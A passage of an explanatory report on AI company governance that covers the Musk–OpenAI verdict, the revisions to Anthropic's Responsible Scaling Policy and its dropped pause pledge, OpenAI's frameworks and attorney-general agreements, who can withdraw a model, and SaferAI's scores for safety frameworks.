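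Musk had filed the case in August 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed. The jury therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had helped with any breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct barred him from suing.

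The verdict does not prove that OpenAI kept its founding promise, or that it never made one. Both sides have overstated the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer said it confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk insisted that the only open question was when the defendants had stolen the charity. The jury did not find that the suit was sabotage or that the defendants had stolen anything.

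Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that his company xAI had a separate appeal against OpenAI there, over trade secrets. State attorneys general, like donors, can hold a charity to its purposes, and California's and Delaware's had reached their own agreements with OpenAI before the trial began.

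## How to read a company's safety policy for what it promises

A safety framework mixes promises with forecasts, hopes and advice to other companies, often within one paragraph. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and runs to 21 pages. A reader can find out what the company promises in it by marking seven things in each sentence.

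- *Whom it binds.* Many sentences in the RSP begin "A frontier developer should". These are advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic can disregard its own advice without breaking its word.
- *The verb.* "Will" usually makes a promise, "expect to" makes a forecast, "aim to" reports a goal, and "may" keeps an option open. But a company that "will strive to" do something has promised only an effort, and outsiders can't measure how hard it tried.
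- *The trigger.* Some promises apply all the time and others only after a certain event. If the event is rare or vaguely described, the promise is worth less.
- *The judge.* Somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and it is usually the company.
- *The exceptions.* These may be in a footnote or an appendix, many pages from the promise.
- *The power to change the text.* One clause, usually near the end, covers the whole document. It is worth reading first.
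- *What follows a breach.* The company might owe someone a remedy, a public admission or only an internal investigation.

One of the firmest sentences in the RSP is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models and of whether the benefits justify them. The sentence binds Anthropic, uses the verb "will", and sets a schedule that readers can check. Anthropic published its first report in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The exceptions let Anthropic redact passages to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, but the promise to publish a report doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will be in it.

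Anthropic can change any sentence in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to publish changes before they took effect, so a customer who used to get at least some notice may now get none.

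The policy gives outsiders no remedy if Anthropic breaks it. If Anthropic missed a report, its staff could complain, anonymously if they wished, and the company would have to investigate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were any good.

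### Four kinds of statement in one policy

The governance section has the strongest wording. It opens with "We commit" and mostly uses "will" after that. Anthropic promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report breaches, and not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders or employees can check most of these promises. But the promises concern procedure, and a company could keep all of them while selling a dangerous model.

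The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are more ambitious and less binding. They cover security, safeguards against misuse and making models behave as intended. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", but it promises to publish them, with redactions, and to report whether it has met them. It also says it "will strive" not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

A company may perform well on a goal it words weakly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and said it had only moderate confidence of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings between April and September.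 Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but its report still offers more than a company that publishes no targets.

Some roadmap goals reappear in a table in the RSP, where they sound firmer. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete ambitious security research projects and "will" reach the jailbreak goal. According to a footnote, the column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones, so a journalist who quoted it alone would misrepresent a goal as a promise.

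The next column holds the industry-wide recommendations, which are much more demanding. For example, once AI can do most AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic includes a company's own chief executive among the people to guard against. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. But it promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has reached the relevant danger levels and, where it matters, whether it meets the recommended standard, so outsiders can see how far it admits to falling short.

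The only promises to hold back a model are in Appendix A, and all of them depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
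| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, delaying as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose three companies are within a few months of one another and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The careless company can't make a strong safety argument, so the second doesn't apply either. Anthropic would be free to continue in the situation that worries people most. This situation is plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays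 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic also judges the evidence in every case. It concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a situation applies. The first two promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence, so Anthropic is normally free to go ahead when it is in doubt.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Much can depend on how a policy defines a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect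 without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. The company would therefore have to achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, and doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

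Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated that the private report's numbers implied 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would give about a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

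On 10 November Anthropic decided that the doubling condition in its policy had been met. It announced this in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company "observes or expects". Including expectations makes sense because by the time a faster trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic had stopped METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

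Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, but it raised the question of whether outside review was now compulsory. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and it defines that term model by model. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. On a literal reading, the company's progress had crossed the threshold but none of its released models had, so the duty of outside review might not yet apply. METR was already reviewing the company's work under a separate arrangement, but someone who relies on the policy should still notice that a company can meet a trigger in one sense without meeting it in the sense that creates the duty.

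### The pledge to pause and what replaced it

Until February 2026 the RSP contained promises much closer to "we would withdraw a dangerous model". In version 2.2 Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) protected against the misuse and theft of models that could, for example, significantly help someone with a basic science degree build a biological weapon.

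If a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the policy allowed the company to first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or sending some requests to a weaker model. If those were not enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the danger threshold. If the risk was theft, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until adequate security was in place. The policy used the word "will" throughout, although Anthropic thought the stronger steps would rarely be necessary.

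It had also promised to write emergency procedures, including ones for restricting access to a deployed model, and to hold exercises. The list of governance commitments in version 3.4 has no equivalent item.

A footnote made the old pledge to stop conditional. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

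Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding requirements into the second group. It also added the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the conditional delays. If Anthropic now justifies a risky decision largely by saying that competitors pose similar risks, it has to explain the comparison, report its efforts to get the industry regulated, and get approval at a higher level than usual. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a voluntary framework and said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

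Anthropic's main argument was that keeping the pledge could have made everyone less safe, because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped work until its safeguards were ready and two competitors carried on, dangerous models would arrive at nearly the same time, from the companies with the weakest protection. Anthropic would also fall behind and no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

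The argument assumes that competitors would not slow down in response. Amodei (2026) himself says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they often copy Anthropic's good practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. He can consistently believe both, because a company gives up much less by copying a testing procedure than by copying a pause. A more serious problem is that every leading company can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them pauses, even if each would gladly have stopped along with the others. Anthropic responds by supporting regulation that binds everyone and by promising, in Appendix A, to match competitors who are careful.

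The footnote makes the timing harder to defend. By May 2025, Anthropic had already foreseen reckless competitors and given itself an exception to the general rule so that it could respond to them. When it rewrote the policy, it gave up the rule even though it said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and that goals work better. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments, though that does not affect the quality of his argument.

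GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises on paper that it won't follow. It welcomed the roadmap and the Risk Reports, but noted that they still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

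GovAI's point about honesty is strong if Anthropic would have broken the pledge under pressure, because then the old text was misleading and the new text is more accurate. But a public pledge can change what a company does under pressure, because managers know that people will notice if they break it. Anthropic credits earlier versions of the RSP with this effect, which it calls a "forcing function". Removing the pledge therefore made the text more accurate partly by making a pause less likely.

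### Remaining free to pause

On 2 April Anthropic issued version 3.1. According to the company's changelog, readers had found the definition of the research threshold and the passage on pausing unclear. Anthropic now stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it, and said this had also been true of version 3.0.

A statement that a company is free to pause creates no duty to anyone. A company is always free not to make something, and the directors of a Delaware company can decide on a pause without a clause in a safety policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, which is at most a promise to think about it. The clause might still help an employee who proposes a pause and is told that the policy doesn't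 call for one.

Anthropic has since used this freedom. On 30 November Amodei announced it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay let it move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard.

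He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He hopes to make such steps formal later. Until then, the company can drop them even more easily than it can drop part of the RSP, which requires a board vote.

The six-week delay is evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because six weeks is a long time when competitors are only a few months apart. The net cost is harder to judge, because the company's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other things may have contributed to the rise. The delay came only nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company may still do something it no longer promises, but without the pledge, a customer would have had no grounds for complaint if Anthropic had started training in November as planned.

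In the same essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition depends on the company's beliefs about AI in general, which makes it different from the old pledge, though the two sound similar. Even several dangerous models would not be enough unless they led Anthropic to that belief.

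### Whether a promise its maker can revise is a commitment

One answer, in line with Gilbert's account, is that the pause pledge was never a commitment in the full sense, because Anthropic could cancel it alone. Its board could do so by a vote, after consulting a trust whose agreement it did not need. Anthropic has also said that it always meant the RSP to be a "living document". On this view, Anthropic changed its mind, as it had reserved the right to do. People who relied on the pledge may be disappointed, but they had no claim on the company, just as a person has no claim on a friend who mentions a plan to give up smoking.

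The other answer is that a company that may change a rule must still follow it until it does. An airline can change its timetable, but passengers who arrive on time under the current one have a complaint if the plane has already left. Likewise, the old pledge bound Anthropic while it was in force. If a model had needed ASL-3 protection in 2025 and the company had kept it on the market without that protection, staff could have reported a breach, and outsiders could fairly have accused the company of one.

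People can also have a complaint about the revision itself. Suppose a researcher turned down a job elsewhere because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic then revised that promise. Although the amendment clause allowed the change, she can say that the company wanted people like her to believe the promise, benefited from their belief, and then left them with the loss. Her claim is weaker than if she had an agreement with the company, since she could have read the clause, but the company may still owe her a good reason for the change and some warning.

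The two answers are consistent if such a pledge binds the company until it changes the text, but gives little assurance about what the text will be in two years. The pledge's value then depends on how often the company revises its promises, and whether it strengthens or weakens them.

| Version | Main changes | For someone relying on the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; more flexible test methods; more internal oversight | Looser tests, stricter procedure |
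| 2.1, March 2025 | New danger thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause pledge replaced by plans, reports and conditional delays | Looser limits, more reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Little change |
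| 3.2, April 2026 | LTBT can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Depends on the model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; complete reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all cleared staff; redactions disclosed | Mixed |

Anthropic has tended to add reporting and oversight while loosening the limits on what it may do. Several changes also came just before the wording would have mattered. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold. Version 3.4 came a week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed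 the current threshold. It specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

The changes may be innocent, since people often discover that a definition is poor only when they have to apply it, and Anthropic admits that this one has been difficult to pin down. An outsider can't tell how much of each change came from this difficulty and how much from convenience. Either way, a promise about a future danger may no longer be in the policy when the danger arrives.

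### Two frameworks at one company

A company may also have more than one policy. Anthropic says that the RSP is not meant to meet every legal requirement and that separate documents cover laws such as California's SB 53. If Anthropic broke its promise in Appendix A to delay a model, it would therefore face a penalty under SB 53 only if its framework for that law contained the same promise.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, called Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than the RSP, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complained that the company had written one document for the law and another "for real". A lawyer advising Anthropic would probably recommend separate documents, since every extra promise in the legal one creates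 a risk of penalties.

OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework (revised in April 2025) and the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026). The first firmly requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have them during development. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached either level and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

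Like Anthropic's old policy, that rule has an exception based on what competitors do, but a narrower one. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. On this point, OpenAI's 2025 policy is more binding than Anthropic's current one.

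A reader can tell whether such a rule has legal force by checking which document the company publishes as its framework under SB 53 and looking there for the same rule with the same verb. The company faces no penalty under that law for breaking a rule that appears only in the other document, though a false public claim about the rule could still violate consumer protection or securities law.

### Whether companies have kept such promises

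In a published review of the RSP's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by loosening the rules, including the three-month interval it had missed. Disclosing the lapses counts in its favour, but a company can also improve its compliance record by loosening the rules it breaks.

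The widest comparison covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. These include testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and used it to score each company's public disclosures.

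OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The researchers also had to decide what vague commitments required, and the companies might have read them differently. Anthropic now publishes its own account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. This makes scoring easier, but a company that writes its own evidence may score well for disclosure without having done better work, so the claims most worth checking are those an outside reviewer has been able to test.

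## Who has the authority on paper to withdraw a model

A promise to withdraw a dangerous model is easier to rely on if a document gives a particular person or body the right to order the withdrawal. AI companies' documents are usually much clearer about who may release a model than about who may withdraw it. A committee that must approve a release can stop it by withholding consent. Once the model is released, though, it stays on sale until somebody acts, and that committee may have no right to order its withdrawal.

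### Working down from the charter

A company's charter overrides its bylaws, and both override its policies. A safety framework is therefore near the bottom. It can tell a reader who normally decides, but it cannot take away a power that the charter gives to someone else. For this reason it helps to start at the top, with who elects and removes the directors, and then work down through the board and its committees, the chief executive, any named safety officer, any advisory group, and the team that handles incidents. At each level, a person or body can have one of five roles:

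- *Decides*: its choice settles the matter.
- *Approves*: the decision needs its consent, so its silence blocks the decision.
- *Vetoes*: it can stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead, so its silence lets the decision through.
- *Advises*: whoever decides hears its view and may ignore it.
- *Is informed*: it learns of the decision, often afterwards.

Suppose a safety committee must approve every launch. It approves a model in May and learns in July that the safeguards don't work. Unless it can also revoke its approval or order a withdrawal, it can only write to the chief executive. Authority also depends on who appoints and dismisses the people at each level. A safety officer's right to say no is weaker than it looks if the chief executive can dismiss the officer.

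### Anthropic's two deciders

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report covering every model publicly available at the time. Colleagues and, usually, outside experts criticise the draft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer in the ordinary case then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They must promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

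The RSO must also separately approve relevant development and deployment decisions. This matters because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months and can release several models in between. As worded, the policy requires both the RSO and the chief executive to consent to a release, but its governance section has no rule for what happens if they disagree. That section describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify who designates them.

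The one exception is when a comparison with the risks from competitors' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was "major". That probably falls to the RSO, who makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy but is also one of the two people whose decision would need approval. The directors and trustees receive the report in any case, and could object if they thought the comparison had counted for more than the chief executive admitted.

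The LTBT can also ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one with reviewers the trust has approved. The trust can also help trigger the compulsory review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models by declaring on its own that a report is "significantly redacted".

A review is only advice, and it may arrive weeks after the model goes on sale. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

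None of these provisions expressly covers withdrawal. The closest one gives the chief executive and the RSO power over deployment plans. Under the policy, Risk Reports explain how Anthropic decided whether to continue deploying its models, so these two people can presumably also decide to stop. The board and the trust approve a report as a condition of moving forward, but the policy gives them no right to recall a model afterwards.

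Under Delaware law, the board manages the company's business, so it can order a model's withdrawal without authorization from the policy, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. The trust has no such general power. It helps choose the directors, which may influence their decisions over several years but won't take a model offline quickly.

The governance section also doesn't name a deputy. If testers find that a released model is giving real help with a biological weapon, and neither the chief executive nor the RSO can be reached, the policy gives nobody else the right to act. Anthropic may well have internal instructions for this situation.

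### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if it reaches a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report on what would prevent harm. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews these reports and can ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or different terms of release.

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the appendix expressly denies any power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The SAG does have the final say on whether an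 ambiguous case falls under the framework, but its role is otherwise advisory.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the RSO is its head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that whoever took the post would lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework, but Appendix B gives the post no right to approve or block a release.

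The appendix has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop quickly. The SAG can handle a report urgently, and its chair "should" coordinate with leadership on an immediate reaction. Anthropic's governance section provides less for emergencies. But the chief executive still decides, and the reaction could be anything from a new filter to a full shutdown. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to take the model offline in the meantime.

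OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and, under the company's safety framework, "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". This power isn't limited to release decisions, so it covers a decision to leave a faulty model on sale. It is the clearest basis for a board-ordered withdrawal in either company's safety framework. However, the text dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had a different structure, and refers to a single OpenAI board, whereas there are now two.

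The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's restructuring, listed this among several signs that the framework is out of date. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but by September 2026 it had classed its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, still under the old text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, so anyone relying on Appendix B should first check that it is still in force.

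### The agreements with two attorneys general

The second board, at OpenAI, resulted from a negotiation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general were in a position to object. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's supervises charitable assets held in that state.

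Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they pressed OpenAI, it announced that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

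In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, on largely the same conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains Bonta's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Jennings's.

The Foundation owns a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. The Foundation has these rights only as long as it keeps the shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

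On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. They can consider profit when they set the price of ChatGPT, but they are not supposed to take lost revenue into account when deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model. In practice, a director could argue that lost revenue matters because OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission.

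The SSC has the most specific powers. It is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models throughout OpenAI. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

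These conditions are harder for OpenAI to escape than a safety framework, which it can rewrite. Neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes. In Gilbert's terms, OpenAI has made a commitment to another party, and only that party can release it. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. A customer could not sue under the California memorandum, because its terms apply only to the parties.

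The memorandum leaves unclear whether OpenAI can narrow the SSC's power to halt releases. It states that the SSC "will continue to have" this power, but the same paragraph requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice before narrowing the power. The attorney general would presumably reply that the first statement rules out any narrowing.

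### Whether halting a release includes withdrawal

The California memorandum and Delaware's list both refer to halting the release of models or AI systems, but neither mentions withdrawing a model that people already use.

The SSC can arguably order a withdrawal anyway. Its oversight extends to deployment, and because OpenAI serves its models over the internet, each day of service could count as a new release. It would also be strange if the SSC could block a launch but could not withdraw the model when a fault came to light a few hours later.

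OpenAI could argue from this wording that the SSC has no power to withdraw a released model. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" appears to make halting a release the strongest measure available, and cutting off millions of users who depend on a product is stronger. An approval right also applies to something the company wants to do, and leaving a model running requires no new action for the SSC to refuse.

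The broader reading fits the purpose of the agreements better, but the contract between the Foundation and the company may settle which reading applies. OpenAI has to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract, but as of September 2026 it had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's powers. Not For Private Gain complained that outsiders cannot tell which decisions OpenAI counts as concerning safety and security.

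If the narrower reading is right, the Foundation's board can still get a model withdrawn by replacing the company's directors with people who will withdraw it. That could take days or weeks, and it works only if the Foundation's directors are willing to dismiss the company's.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, every member of the OpenAI Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had recently joined both boards, each run a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

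On paper, the overlap creates no conflict over safety, because a director has to put the mission first on either board. But people who approved a release as directors of the company are unlikely to condemn it later as directors of the Foundation. Their threat to replace the company's board is also much less credible if they would have to remove themselves.

The memorandum deals with this partly by training. Anyone on both boards must take an annual course on their duties to each, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides the chair of the SSC, who serves only on the Foundation's board. (Delaware Public Media described this as adding two independent members to the SSC, which the official texts do not require.)

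The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition as the state's press release words it. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, although he serves the same purpose.

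### A legal document that names no officer

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility for risk management to two companies rather than to a person (section 6). OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's SB 53 for covered models in the United States, and OpenAI can face penalties under that law if it breaks the framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice, and its board oversees the most serious risks "for EU purposes". That board would be the natural body to stop supply within the EU, but section 6 does not say that it can.

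Section 6 refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments. The document with legal force therefore leaves the question of who decides to a voluntary document that predates the present structure. A regulator might argue that the reference makes Appendix B part of the legal framework, but OpenAI could answer that it was only pointing readers to more detail.

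Other passages use the passive voice and don't name who decides. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards, and if the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved".

The framework has slightly more on models already in use. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must record its reasons and foreseeable conditions in which they might no longer hold. The list could serve as withdrawal criteria, but OpenAI does not promise any particular action if one of the conditions occurs. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it does promise a new risk assessment and an updated report if the grounds for accepting the risk have been seriously undermined.

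OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain" them. An urgent withdrawal would probably begin with one of these teams. The framework's summary of the plan does not specify whether a team may suspend a model on its own or needs approval from someone more senior.

### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

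The widest survey of such documents is by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

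Each company scored from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent on each criterion. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher initially assessed three areas and another assessed governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The table also gives each company's governance score and two of the criteria within it: whether the framework has a clear procedure for deciding on development and release, and whether it establishes an executive risk officer.

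| Company | Overall | Governance | Release decisions | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
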